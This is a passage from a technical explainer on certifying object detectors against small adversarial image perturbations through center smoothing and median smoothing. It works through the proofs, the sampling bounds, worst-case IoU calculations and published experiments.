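Part of the loss arises because the proof must allow for the worst case at x′. At ε = σ, a ball of radius R has to cover at least 84% of the outputs for noisy copies of the clean input, whereas the smallest ball has to hold only half. In the example of the shifting box, half of the noisy boxes lie within 0.027 of the center, which is about half of R. If the outputs at x′ clustered as tightly, the two balls would give a bound of about 0.08 instead of 0.11. But a perturbation might spread the outputs out, and the clean sample guarantees only that some ball of radius R holds at least half of them.

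For general distances, knowing that the ball holds more than half of the outputs at x′ is not enough to prove a bound smaller than 2R. Suppose the outputs are numbers, the clean center is 0 and R is 1. At x′, let 26% of the outputs be −1, 25% be 1, 25% be 2.98 and 24% be 100. The ball around 0 holds 51% of them. The smallest ball that holds at least half contains the values 1 and 2.98, so its center is 1.99, which is almost 2R from the clean center.

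Using a sampled center can weaken the guarantee by more than the step from 2R to 3R suggests, because it can also increase R. Suppose that on each noisy copy, the base model outputs the true region minus one of ten equal parts, chosen at random. The full region is the exact center, at distance 0.1 from every output. With R = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an IoU of at least 0.8. But the full region never appears in the sample, so the program returns one of the incomplete regions. Any two different outputs are 0.2 apart, which makes R = 0.2 and lowers the guaranteed IoU to 0.4. The program's output actually changes by at most 0.2, since it is always one of the same ten regions.

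Better search methods can reduce this loss. If a program always finds a ball within a factor β of the smallest one, the bound becomes (1 + β)R. For the ordinary ℓ2 distance, existing algorithms can bring β as close to 1 as desired. Kumar and Goldstein note that their method finds the optimal radius when the base model has only a few possible outputs.

For boxes, the proof suggests a further option that the published method does not use. Step 5 requires only that the clean output be among the candidates for the center at x′. A program could fix a grid of candidate boxes in advance and always return the grid box with the smallest median distance to the sample. The box returned for x would then be a candidate at x′, so the bound would be 2R apart from sampling error. A coarse grid would make R slightly larger, and the search would take more distance calculations but no extra runs of the detector.

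Center smoothing can certify a smaller output change than averaging, even with the factor of three. Kumar and Goldstein applied it to networks that compress and reconstruct small images, and measured output change by ℓ2 distance. For averaged outputs, an earlier general bound allowed a change of 19.04 on 28 × 28 grey images and 37.69 on 32 × 32 colour images at ε = 2σ. The center smoothing certificates were lower at every radius they tested. Like the mean-only bound on averaged box coordinates, the earlier bound does not depend on how closely the outputs agree.

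### Distances that are not quite metrics

The proof uses only the distance's symmetry and the triangle inequality, so it still holds when two different outputs are at distance 0, as happens with some measures that ignore an image's overall brightness. If a distance depends on the order of the two outputs, Kumar and Goldstein replace it with the sum or the larger of its values in the two orders.

The triangle inequality itself can be weaker. Suppose that

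d(a, c) ≤ γ · (d(a, b) + d(b, c))

for some constant γ of at least 1. The theorem's bound then becomes 2γR. With a sampled center, two outputs in the best ball may be 2γr apart, so the bound is γ(R + 2γR) = γ(1 + 2γ)R. Squared distances satisfy the weaker inequality with γ = 2, because (s + t)² is never more than 2(s² + t²). One example is LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, which adds up squared differences between the features that a neural network computes for them. Its bound is 10R. For squared distances, taking square roots first gives a slightly better result. The root is a true distance, so it changes by at most 3√R, and the squared distance by at most 9R.

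The weaker inequality also covers the Dice coefficient, an overlap measure common in medical imaging, defined as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The Dice distance, one minus this coefficient, isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. If A and B are disjoint and of equal size, each is at distance 1/3 from their union but at distance 1 from the other. The smallest constant that works is γ = 1.5, which gives a bound of 6R. Certifying the Jaccard distance and converting the result to Dice is better, and is possible because each measure determines the other. If the noisy outputs lie within a Dice distance of 0.05, the direct bound is 0.30, while converting from the Jaccard bound gives 0.17.

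### Other kinds of noise and attack

The argument relies on the noise being Gaussian only in the probability-shift bound. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, point out that this bound can be replaced with the corresponding one for any other kind of noise. For example, Laplace noise gives certificates against perturbations of limited ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), and randomly flipping bits gives certificates against a limited number of changed bits. The step from R to 2R or 3R stays the same.

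The paper also mentions patch attacks, in which the attacker can completely change a small area of the image, for example with a sticker. One defense runs the model on copies that each show only a single vertical strip of the image. Suppose the image is 300 pixels wide and the patch is 20 pixels wide. Each strip is 30 pixels wide and starts at a random column, wrapping around at the edge. Then 49 of the 300 possible strips touch the patch, so the patch can change the probability of any event by at most 49/300, or about 16%, and R must cover more than 66.3% of the outputs. This defense is difficult to use for object detection because the base model would have to place a box after seeing only a tenth of the image.

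Schuchardt and colleagues also prove that center smoothing preserves symmetries. If mirroring the image mirrors the base model's box, the same holds for the smoothed model, because mirroring two boxes doesn't change their IoU and mirroring the noise doesn't change its distribution. A certificate for one image then also covers perturbed images that the attacker has mirrored, once the resulting box is mirrored back. Real detectors often have such symmetries only approximately.

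One test of center smoothing used a network that predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule. Rotating a molecule should rotate the forces, and center smoothing preserves this property, whereas taking the median of each coordinate separately generally does not. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the average certified bound on the change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average error. These perturbations are extremely small, since neighbouring atoms are typically about 100,000 femtometres apart.

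### Noisy outputs that fall into separate groups

Suppose an image shows two cars, and a detector that returns a single box finds the left one on 60% of the noisy copies and the right one on 40%. Center smoothing returns a box on the left car, but any ball of radius below 1 around that box contains only the 60% of outputs on the left car. The certificate therefore covers at most ε = σΦ⁻¹(0.6), or about 0.25σ. A larger perturbation could move the smoothed model's box to the right car. At ε = σ, for example, it could reduce the left car's share to 23%.

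*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* offers a method for outputs that form separate groups. It sorts the noisy outputs into clusters and takes a trimmed average of each, as in α-smoothing. The smoothed model then returns one of these averages at random, with probability equal to that cluster's share of the outputs. The certificate bounds the probability that the output falls in an accepted region, and each cluster has its own region.

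This doesn't restore the overlap guarantee. In the example with two cars, the accepted regions would contain boxes around each car. The output could be a box around the left car for a clean image and a box around the right car for a perturbed one. Both boxes would be accepted, even though their IoU is 0. Even two runs on the same clean image would return different cars 48% of the time.

The bound also weakens quickly as the radius grows. Suppose 98% of each group lies in its accepted region, the method discards 40% of the values at each end, and the sample is very large. The formula then guarantees a probability of only about 23% at ε = 0.5σ and almost zero at ε = σ. The guarantee is this low because the formula bounds each cluster and each accepted region separately, so it must allow for many outputs that stay in their cluster but leave the accepted region. Treating "the output lies in any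 accepted region" as a single event avoids this. For one noisy output picked at random, the probability-shift bound then gives 94% at ε = 0.5σ and 85% at ε = σ.

Clustering is more useful when either of two answers is acceptable but their average is not. The paper tests it on a simulated quadrotor (a small four-rotor aircraft) that can pass an obstacle on either side. In one set of 100 flights, the original controller crashed 36 times. Averaging the noisy outputs after discarding extremes raised this to 41, because the average of the two routes led straight at the obstacle. With clustering, the controller crashed 10 times. These crash counts are measured rather than certified, because the certificate covers only the controller's output at a single moment.

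Applying the method to boxes would raise another difficulty, because the proof requires every input within the radius to use the same division into clusters, but the published algorithm computes that division from the noisy outputs at x. A deployed detector that receives only x′ would need a division fixed in advance, such as one based on the parts of the image.

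## Computing the center smoothing certificate from samples

The 2R and 3R bounds depend on the probability that a noisy output lies in a given ball, which a program can only estimate from samples. Kumar and Goldstein use two algorithms. Smooth takes an image and either returns a box or abstains. Certify takes the image and an input radius ε and returns the certified distance D. Both add safety margins for sampling error, which greatly weaken the certificate when ε is large compared with σ.

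### Smooth: choosing a box and checking it

Smooth has four steps.

1. Run the base model on n noisy copies of the image.
2. Pick the output with the smallest median distance to the whole sample. Call it z and its median distance r, so that the ball of radius r around z holds at least half of the sample.
3. Run the base model on n fresh noisy copies, and compute the share ρ of the new outputs that lie in this ball.
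4. Return z if ρ is high enough. Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 needs fresh copies because the program chose the ball to contain half of the first batch, so a test on that batch would always succeed.

Hoeffding's inequality links these counts to the true shares. For any ball fixed before the sampling, the probability that the sampled share is too high by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to a share that is too low. Smooth uses the inequality twice, with the margin

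Δ₁ = √( ln(2/α₁) / 2n )

so each use fails with probability at most α₁/2. The first use concerns the size of the ball. The smallest ball that truly holds a share ½ + Δ₁ of the outputs will also hold at least half of the first batch, so the program's ball has at most twice its radius. The second use shows that the true share in the program's ball is at least ρ − Δ₁.

The proof also needs a slack, Δ. It uses two balls that must together hold more than 100% of the noisy outputs at the perturbed image x′. One comes from running Smooth at x′, and because of sampling error it may hold slightly less than half. Kumar and Goldstein allow it to hold as little as ½ − Δ and require the other ball, around the clean box, to hold more than ½ + Δ, so the total still exceeds 100%. Smooth abstains unless Δ₁ is at most Δ and ρ is at least ½ + Δ₁ − Δ.

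The face-detection experiment uses n = 5,000, α₁ = 0.005 and Δ = 0.05. Δ₁ is then about 0.0245, so Smooth returns a box if at least 2,373 of the 5,000 fresh outputs (47.45%) lie in the ball. A smaller Δ would give better certificates but more abstentions.

### Certify: measuring the radius

Certify starts from the box z that Smooth returned.

1. Run the base model on m new noisy copies and compute the distance from z to each output.
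2. Compute the share that the ball around z must hold on the clean image: p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ).
3. Add a margin for sampling error: q = p + √( ln(1/α₂) / 2m ).
4. Let R be the smallest distance that covers a share q of the sample, and return D = 3R.

The formula for p comes from inverting the probability-shift bound. If the ball contains more than a fraction p of the outputs at x, it contains more than a fraction ½ + Δ of the outputs at every x′ within the input radius of x.

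The margin in step 3 comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which covers balls of every radius around z at once. With probability at least 1 − α₂, every ball's true share is at least its sampled share minus the margin. The bound must hold for every radius because Certify chooses R after seeing the distances, so Hoeffding's inequality, which covers one ball fixed in advance, would not be enough.

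One batch of samples can therefore be used for any number of input radii, because only p changes with the radius. In a test on molecular forces, Schuchardt and colleagues certified each arrangement of atoms at 1,000 radii, which took about 38 seconds per arrangement for one network.

### A worked example at ε = 2σ

With Δ = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(0.55) is about 0.126, so p = Φ(2.126) ≈ 0.9832. For m = 10,000 and α₂ = 0.005, the margin is 0.0163, which gives q ≈ 0.9995. The ball must cover at least 9,996 of the 10,000 sampled boxes, so R is the fifth-largest sampled distance.

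In the earlier example of the shifting box, perfect knowledge of the noisy outputs gave a guaranteed IoU of 0.739 at ε = 2σ. The slack Δ alone lowers this guarantee to about 0.73. The DKW margin then lowers it to about 0.61, because R now depends on the most extreme shifts in the sample.

Missed objects do even more damage when the certificate is computed from samples. Five misses in 10,000 are enough to push R to 1 and make the certificate worthless, whereas the limit with perfect knowledge was about 2.3%.

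### How the sample size limits the input radius

Even if all m sampled boxes were identical, the DKW inequality would only prove that the ball contains at least 1 − √(ln(1/α₂)/(2m)) of the probability mass. At ε = 2σ, this bound must reach 0.9832, which takes about 9,400 samples. With fewer, q exceeds 1 and Certify fails for every image, however stable the detector is. The face-detection experiment uses 10,000 samples, just above this minimum.

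The same calculation gives an upper limit on ε/σ for a given number of samples. The middle column below shows this limit for Δ = 0.05 and α₂ = 0.005. The last column shows the limit from an exact binomial calculation, which Kumar and Goldstein do not use.

| Samples m | Largest ε/σ with the DKW margin | Largest ε/σ with an exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.51 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 3.15 |
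| 100,000 | 2.44 | 3.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.82 | 4.28 |

Certifying ε = 3σ with the DKW margin would take about 3.4 million samples per image.

The DKW margin is wider than necessary here because it is the same for every share, although a share close to 1 can be estimated much more precisely than one close to ½. Voráček notes that the error of a good binomial interval shrinks like 1/√n for shares in the middle of the range but like 1/n at the ends.

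For a single input radius chosen in advance, we can replace the margin with an exact calculation. If R is the largest of m sampled distances, it is too small only when all m fall within the closest fraction p of the distribution, which has probability at most pᵐ. For p = 0.9832, this drops below 0.005 at m = 314, so 314 samples are enough for a certificate at ε = 2σ, instead of about 9,400. With 10,000 samples, R could be roughly the 135th-largest distance instead of the fifth-largest, and the guaranteed IoU in the shifting-box example would rise from 0.61 to about 0.72. However, certifying several radii from the same samples would require dividing the failure probability α₂ among them.

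A user who only wants to know whether the IoU stays above a chosen value may need even fewer samples. To guarantee an IoU of 0.5, for example, Certify must show that more than a share p of the noisy boxes lie within 1/6 of z. This is a yes-or-no event with a fixed threshold, so Voráček's confidence sequences apply to it, although he developed them for classifiers. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with high probability all the intervals are correct simultaneously. Certify can therefore stop sampling as soon as an interval lies entirely above or below p.

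The number of copies Smooth needs can't be reduced as much, because the shares it estimates are close to ½, where Hoeffding's inequality is already fairly tight. With Δ = 0.05 and α₁ = 0.005, each of its two batches needs at least 1,199 copies.

### The face-detection experiment

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on MTCNN, a widely used face detector, with photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They used the existing detector without training it on noisy images. They certified input radii from 0.1 to 0.5 on fifty random test images, once with ε = σ and once with ε = 2σ, at an overall confidence of 99%.

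At ε = 2σ, the median certified distance D over the fifty images stayed below 0.2 for every input radius. Kumar and Goldstein conclude from this that even the worst box under attack overlaps the clean box by at least 80%. But a median below 0.2 shows only that at least 25 of the images had such a certificate. The others may have had a much weaker one or none.

For an image with D = 0.2, R is about 0.067, so at least 9,996 of its 10,000 sampled boxes must have an IoU of 0.933 or more with the returned box. At most four noisy copies can have no box or a box somewhere else. Among the 9,996, a box that differs from the returned box only by a sideways shift can be off by at most 3.4% of its width, or 3.4 pixels for a face 100 pixels wide. MTCNN's boxes on the median image were this stable at every noise level from 0.05 to 0.25. Since R was close to the largest sampled distance, a larger m would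 probably have lowered D.

For the same input radius, D was lower with ε = 2σ than with ε = σ. Kumar and Goldstein suggest that a higher ε/σ means less noise, so the noisy outputs lie closer together. But a higher ε/σ also requires the ball to cover more of these outputs, 99.95% instead of 88.6%. If the boxes shifted sideways by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation proportional to σ, the two effects would nearly cancel, and R would be about 10% larger at ε = 2σ. The lower D suggests that the spread of MTCNN's boxes grows faster than the noise, or that MTCNN misses more faces at high noise.

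Smoothing can move the box even without an attack. Kumar and Goldstein measure this shift by the smoothing error, the Jaccard distance between the base model's box and the smoothed model's box on the same clean image. The median smoothing error grew with the input radius but stayed well below D. In their sample pictures, the two boxes almost coincide on most faces.

Each certificate in this experiment takes 20,000 runs of the detector: 5,000 to choose the box, 5,000 to check it and 10,000 to measure R. Returning a box without a certificate still takes the first 10,000 runs. Kumar and Goldstein report that, across all their experiments, each input took one to three minutes on a single graphics card from 2018.

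### Abstention at the perturbed image

The certificate bounds the distance D between two boxes, so it applies only if Smooth returns a box for both images. Smooth may abstain at the perturbed image, and attackers may be able to exploit such abstentions in smoothed classifiers.

Center smoothing is much less exposed to such an attack. Some ball still holds half of the noisy boxes, however widely a perturbation scatters them. Smooth abstains only when the ball chosen from the first batch holds noticeably fewer outputs in the second, and for large n this happens only through unlucky sampling. For outputs that vary continuously, a normal approximation puts the chance of abstaining at roughly 1 in 200 with n = 5,000 and 1 in 500,000 with n = 10,000. Schuchardt and colleagues used 10,000 samples for each batch, with the same Δ and α₁, and their smoothed model never abstained.

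These estimates treat the center as fixed, but the DKW inequality can also account for the choice among n possible centers. With n = 50,000, it keeps the chance of abstaining below one in a million for any image, so an attacker gains almost nothing by trying to cause an abstention.

### What the 99% confidence covers

Kumar and Goldstein state a single 99% guarantee for all perturbed images within the input radius. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim of 99% confidence for any given pair of a clean and a perturbed image.

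The 0.5% failure probability α₂ applies once, to the measurement of R on the clean image. If that measurement is good, R is valid for every perturbed image at once. The 0.5% for α₁ applies separately to each perturbed image x′, because each run of Smooth draws new noise. An attacker who submits 1,000 altered copies of an image could therefore get up to five boxes beyond D on average, even with a valid R. The actual number is probably much lower, since Hoeffding's inequality is conservative.

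*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* states explicitly, in its theorem for the clustered method, that the probability bound holds for each perturbation separately and already accounts for the fresh noise at the perturbed image.

The attacker also must not know the noise in advance. If the program reused the same noise for every image, an attacker could search for a perturbation at which that noise gives an unrepresentative sample. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this problem in their own work by assuming that the defender draws new noise for every query, after the attacker has chosen the perturbation.

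In deployment, the input image may already be perturbed. Certify can still run on it, because the original image is within distance ε of it. The certificate then bounds the distance between the box returned for the perturbed image and the box Smooth would return for the original.

### Certifying that there is no box

If two empty outputs count as identical, center smoothing also certifies the absence of a box. If noise makes a detector miss a face on every sampled copy, Smooth returns "no box", every sampled distance is 0, and D is 0, the best possible value. The certificate correctly shows that no perturbation within the radius can make a box appear, even though the smoothed model has missed the face.

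A low D alone therefore doesn't show that the smoothed detector works. If the base model finds the face on the clean image, a smoothing error of 1 reveals the problem. If the base model also misses the face, both the smoothing error and D are 0.

### Cheaper sampling

Several recent methods try to avoid the thousands of model runs that smoothing takes, but they are designed for classifiers. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy runs with a calculation. They treat the network's internal features as a linear function of the input near x, so Gaussian noise on the input produces approximately Gaussian noise in the class scores. They then convert the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and draw samples from it. Drawing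 these samples takes very little computation because it doesn't require running the network. On a Raspberry Pi 4 and a small Nvidia computer, the method was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

This approach does not carry over to boxes as it stands. The Dirichlet distribution describes class probabilities, so a detector would need a different distribution for box positions. The linear approximation is also a problem because non-maximum suppression can make the final output jump after a tiny change in the scores. Lin and colleagues present their certificates as formal guarantees, but the confidence interval covers only the error from using finitely many Dirichlet samples, not the error of the linear approximation. That approximation is meant for small noise vectors, but the ones used in smoothing are usually large.

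Zargarbashi and colleagues keep the noise but weaken the guarantee. Their proxy certificate is a rule that takes little compute, such as accepting a prediction if the classifier's top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They use a few unlabeled images to set the threshold so that, even under attack, the rule accepts a label changed by the perturbation on at most a chosen share of future inputs.

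On ImageNet, with an input radius of 0.14, σ = 0.5 and a permitted share of 5%, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images using 1,950 model runs per certificate. The proxy certified 56.1% with a single run. Using the full certificate only when the proxy failed to certify an image certified 72.4%, with an average of 779 runs. Choosing the label took another 50 runs in each case.

The same calibration should work for boxes if "the box moved by more than D" replaces "the label changed", though Zargarbashi and colleagues did not test this. The savings would be smaller than for classifiers because, in the face-detection setting, a proxy could replace the 10,000 runs that measure R, but Smooth would still need its own 10,000 to find and check the box. The guarantee would also become an average over images, so it could hold across a stream of photographs and still fail consistently for one kind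 of object, such as small or partly hidden faces.

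## Median smoothing: from coordinate bounds to the worst-case IoU

Median smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues introduced a year before center smoothing, treats a box as four separate numbers, whereas center smoothing compares whole boxes. The smoothed model returns the median of each edge position over noisy copies of the input, and other percentiles of the same outputs bound how far each median can move. A geometric argument then converts the four resulting intervals into the lowest IoU that any box within them can have.

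### Why the average edge has a loose bound

The bound on an average coordinate is loose because it ignores how tightly the noisy outputs cluster. Chiang and colleagues point out that it also depends on where the object is in the image. At ε = 0.5σ in the earlier example of a 640-pixel image, a left edge that averages 320 pixels may move by about 123 pixels either way. One that averages 64 pixels may move only between about 24 and 139, a range less than half as wide, even if the detector is equally steady in both places. The bound gives no guarantee for a coordinate without known limits.

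Measuring the variance helps only when there are no outliers. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies put the left edge within a pixel of 320, and the other 1% put it at 600 because the detector picks a different object. The edge's standard deviation is about 28 pixels. At ε = 1.44σ, the variance bound from the section on fixed reference boxes lets the average move by about 73 pixels. The outliers barely affect the median, which the bound derived below keeps within a pixel of 320.

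### The percentile lemma

Let f now stand for one number in the base model's output, such as the left edge. For any share p between 0 and 1, define the percentile

h_p(x) = the smallest y for which P[f(x + η) ≤ y] ≥ p

The smoothed model returns the median, h_0.5(x). For every perturbation δ of length at most ε, the lemma gives

h_a(x) ≤ h_0.5(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

Two percentiles measured on the clean image enclose the median for every perturbed image. The proof applies the probability-shift bound once in each direction.

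1. Let u be the upper percentile h_b(x). Under noise at x, the event "f is at most u" has probability at least Φ(ε/σ).
2. Under noise at x + δ, the same event has probability at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of the outputs there are at most u, so their median is too.
3. Now take any y below the lower percentile h_a(x). Under noise at x, the event "f is at most y" has probability less than Φ(−ε/σ).
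4. Under noise at x + δ, its probability is therefore less than Φ(−ε/σ + ε/σ), again one half. Fewer than half of the outputs are at most y, so the median there is above y. Since this is true of every y below h_a(x), the median can't be below h_a(x).

Chiang and colleagues prove the lemma for any percentile, not only the median, and use slightly different definitions for the upper and lower bounds. The definitions give different values only when the possible outputs have a gap exactly at the share p.

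The guaranteed interval is narrower when the outputs cluster more tightly. If the noisy edge positions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the median can move by at most 2ε/σ pixels. No tighter bound is possible from the distribution of noisy outputs alone, because for any such distribution there is a base model whose median moves all the way to the percentile that bounds it. The output of this model depends only on the input's position along the direction of the perturbation.

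The lemma applies to any numerical output. Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic BIQA*, use it to bound the scores of networks that rate image quality, so that someone trying to inflate a score can raise it by at most a known amount. They place a small denoising network in front of the rating network, as Chiang and colleagues do with their detector. The proof still holds because the denoiser becomes part of the base model.

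### From 2,000 samples to two bounds

In their main experiment, Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so ε/σ is 1.44. Since Φ(1.44) ≈ 0.925, the lemma uses the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. A program has to estimate these from a sample of noisy outputs, choosing values far enough out to allow for sampling error.

Sort the n sampled values as K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ, and let u be the true upper percentile, which is unknown. The value K_q is a safe upper bound if it is at least u. It fails only when q or more of the samples lie strictly below u, and each sample does so with probability at most b. The probability that K_q is safe is therefore at least

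Σ C(n, i) · bⁱ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to q − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from n. The program picks the smallest q for which this sum reaches the required confidence.

The sum printed in Chiang and colleagues' paper runs from i = 1 to q instead, so it wrongly counts as a success the case where exactly q samples lie below u, in which K_q is too small. The error has almost no effect in practice. With 2,000 samples and the paper's confidence of 99.999% per bound, the correct sum selects the 1,899th value and the printed one selects the 1,898th, whose true confidence is 99.9989%. By symmetry, the correct lower bound is the 102nd value. The sampling correction thus widens the percentiles from 7.5 and 92.5 to about 5 and 95.

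The number of samples also limits the input radius. Even the largest of 2,000 values is safe at this confidence only if b is at most about 0.994, so ε can't exceed about 2.53σ.

The 99.999% confidence applies to one bound on one number. A box with a label has five numbers and ten bounds. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 0.01%. For 100 boxes, it is at most 1%. The union bound does not require independence, so the program can use the same noisy copies for all the bounds.

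The lemma bounds the true median at the perturbed image, but the program returns the median of a new sample. In the worst case, exactly half of the outputs at the perturbed image lie below the upper bound, so the sampled median has about an even chance of exceeding it. Adding slack, as in center smoothing, fixes this. If the upper bound must cover 55.4% of those outputs rather than 50%, the chance that the sampled median exceeds it is below 0.001% by Hoeffding's inequality. The sampled percentiles then widen further, to about 3.6 and 96.4.

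### Labels and other discrete outputs

The median of whole numbers can be a whole number, whereas their average usually is not. Chiang and colleagues use this property to smooth class labels. They treat the label number as a fifth coordinate, compute its two bounds, and certify the label if the bounds are equal.

The numbering of the classes is arbitrary, though, and it affects the result. Suppose 1 stands for person, 2 for bicycle and 3 for car, and the label predicted for the noisy copies is "person" 45% of the time, "bicycle" 15% and "car" 40%. The median label is "bicycle", the least common of the three, while a majority vote would return "person".

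This label would not get a certificate at ε = 1.44σ, because its bounds are 1 and 3. The bounds agree only if at most 7.5% of the noisy labels have a lower number and at most 7.5% a higher one, so the certified label needs at least 85% of the votes. The numbering can also make a label easier to certify. If 86% of the copies give label 2 and the others split evenly between 1 and 3, median smoothing certifies the label at this radius, but the formula for majority voting gives a radius of only 1.28σ.

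### A median box that no copy produced

Chiang and colleagues list as an advantage of percentile smoothing that it always returns a possible output of the base model. They write that when the noisy copies yield two distinct boxes, the method selects one of them instead of averaging the two. This holds for each coordinate separately but can fail for the whole box.

Suppose the detector returns each of these boxes on a third of the noisy copies:

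| | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 100 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| Box B | 300 | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| Box C | 500 | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Median of each column | 300 | 300 | 400 | 400 |

The median box takes its left and right edges from B and its top and bottom edges from A. It doesn't overlap any of the three boxes, so it may well surround empty background. It is still a proper rectangle, because every noisy box has its left edge at or before its right edge, and medians preserve that order.

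With only two distinct boxes, this can happen only if they tie exactly, because otherwise the more common one supplies all four medians. It also can't happen when the certificate is strong. In the example, the left edge's 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles are 100 and 500, so the guarantee allows almost any box. If more than 92.5% of the noisy boxes form a tight group, all four medians and all eight bounds fall within that group's range. The median box may still combine edges from different copies, but it will closely resemble the boxes the detector returned. The practical form of center smoothing avoids the problem because it always returns one of the sampled boxes.

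### Why the lowest IoU is at a corner combination

Given a lower and an upper bound for each edge, we want the lowest IoU that any box within these bounds can have with a fixed target box. The target may be the ground truth or the smoothed model's own box on the clean image. We only need to check the 16 boxes that have every edge at one end of its interval. Chiang and colleagues use this fact without proof. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, derive it from the partial derivatives of IoU, which measure how IoU changes when one edge moves and the other three stay fixed.

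Consider the right edge, and suppose the box and the target overlap. Let the box have width W and height H, the overlap have width v and height k, and the target have area T. The intersection has area I = kv, and the union has area U = T + WH − kv.

If the right edge is already beyond the target's right edge, moving it farther out enlarges the union at rate H and leaves the intersection unchanged. The IoU therefore falls at the rate

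I · H / U²

If the right edge is short of the target's right edge, moving it outward enlarges the intersection at rate k and the union at rate H − k. By the quotient rule, the IoU changes at the rate

(k · U − I · (H − k)) / U² = k · (T + H · (W − v)) / U²

The overlap can't be wider than the box, so W − v is never negative and the whole expression is positive. The IoU therefore falls as the edge moves away from the target's edge in either direction. By symmetry, the same is true of the other three edges. If the boxes don't overlap, the IoU is 0 and can't fall further.

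If three edges are fixed, the IoU is therefore lowest when the fourth is at one end of its interval. Moving each edge in turn to whichever end gives the lower IoU changes any box within the bounds into one of the 16 combinations. No move raises the IoU, so one of these combinations gives the worst case. The exception is when the lowest possible right edge is at or before the highest possible left edge, or the same is true vertically. The box can then collapse to nothing, and the worst-case IoU is 0.

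For example, let the target have its left and top edges at 100 and its right and bottom edges at 200. Suppose each edge can move up to 10 pixels inward or 5 pixels outward. The 16 combinations give these values:

| Edges moved outward | Combinations | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.83 |

The worst box has all four edges 10 pixels inside the target. It measures 80 by 80 pixels, so its IoU is 6,400/10,000 = 0.64. If only one edge had moved in by 10 pixels, the IoU would have been 0.9.

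### The looser bound from interval arithmetic

A more mechanical approach bounds each part of the IoU formula separately. In the example, the intersection is at least 80 × 80 = 6,400 square pixels, and the area of the box is at most 110 × 110 = 12,100. The union is then at most 10,000 + 12,100 − 6,400 = 15,700, and the IoU is at least 6,400/15,700, or about 0.41. This bound is valid but much too low, because it combines the intersection of the smallest box with the area of the largest, and no single box has both.

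The difference can decide whether a certificate succeeds, since 0.64 passes the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.41 does not. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues used interval arithmetic as their baseline. In one test on synthetic images of runways, it certified 25.0% of the boxes, while the exact minimum certified 97.2%.

Their printed formula for the baseline adds the intersection in the denominator instead of subtracting it. This must be a misprint, at least for the upper bound, because it would give two identical boxes an IoU of 1/3. The lower bound would still be valid but even looser, at 0.20 in the example.

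### Bounds on the center and size

Many detectors predict a box's center, width and height instead of its edges. Converting intervals for these numbers into intervals for the edges loses information. Suppose the center can be up to 7.5 pixels from the target's center in each direction, and the width and height can each be 80 to 110 pixels. The left edge can then be anywhere from 87.5 to 117.5, and the right edge from 182.5 to 212.5. The true worst-case IoU is 0.64, but checking the 16 combinations of extreme edge positions gives 0.42, because they include a box 65 pixels wide and high, which the original width and height intervals rule out.

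*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion. It shows that, given limits on the center and size, the highest and lowest IoU must occur among at most 169 candidate boxes. These include boxes whose edges line up with the target's, because the IoU formula has a kink there. On an SSD detector, its IoU ranges were 51% to 65% narrower than those from the edge-based method of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues.

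The 16 combinations of extreme centers and extreme sizes are again enough to find the lowest IoU. If the size is fixed, moving the center changes only the overlap, which grows as the box slides onto the target and shrinks as it slides off. If the center is fixed, the IoU rises and then falls as the box widens. In both cases the minimum is at an end of the interval. The additional candidates are needed only for the highest IoU.

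Median smoothing allows the same choice, because the percentile lemma applies to any number computed from the output. A program could smooth the box's center, width and height instead of its edges. This would help most when noise shifts a box without resizing it, since the bounds on width and height would then be very tight.

### Rotated boxes in three dimensions

Self-driving cars need three-dimensional boxes that can rotate with the vehicles they surround. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies median smoothing to detectors that combine a camera image with a LiDAR point cloud, a set of distance measurements made with laser pulses. Each box has seven numbers: three for its center, three for its width, height and length, and one for its rotation as seen from above. The smoothed model returns the median of each number.

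The attacker in this setting doesn't alter individual pixels but chooses how far the car ahead is rotated or how far away it is. These changes are far too large for an ordinary ℓ2 certificate. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the range of angles into intervals of 0.1 degrees and treat every scene within an interval as a small perturbation of the scene at one end. If the image changes by at most M₁ within an interval and the point cloud by at most M₂, and the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂, the percentile lemma holds with ε/σ replaced by

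√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²)

To find M₁ and M₂, they assume that no two scenes within an interval differ by more than the scenes at its two ends. The certificates depend on this assumption, which they checked on sampled images but did not prove.

The 16-corner result doesn't apply to rotated boxes, because their edges aren't parallel to the target's. Huang and colleagues instead divide a lower bound on the intersection by an upper bound on the union.

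1. For the intersection, they use the smallest allowed width, height and length. For any given center and angle, shrinking the box can only reduce the shared volume.
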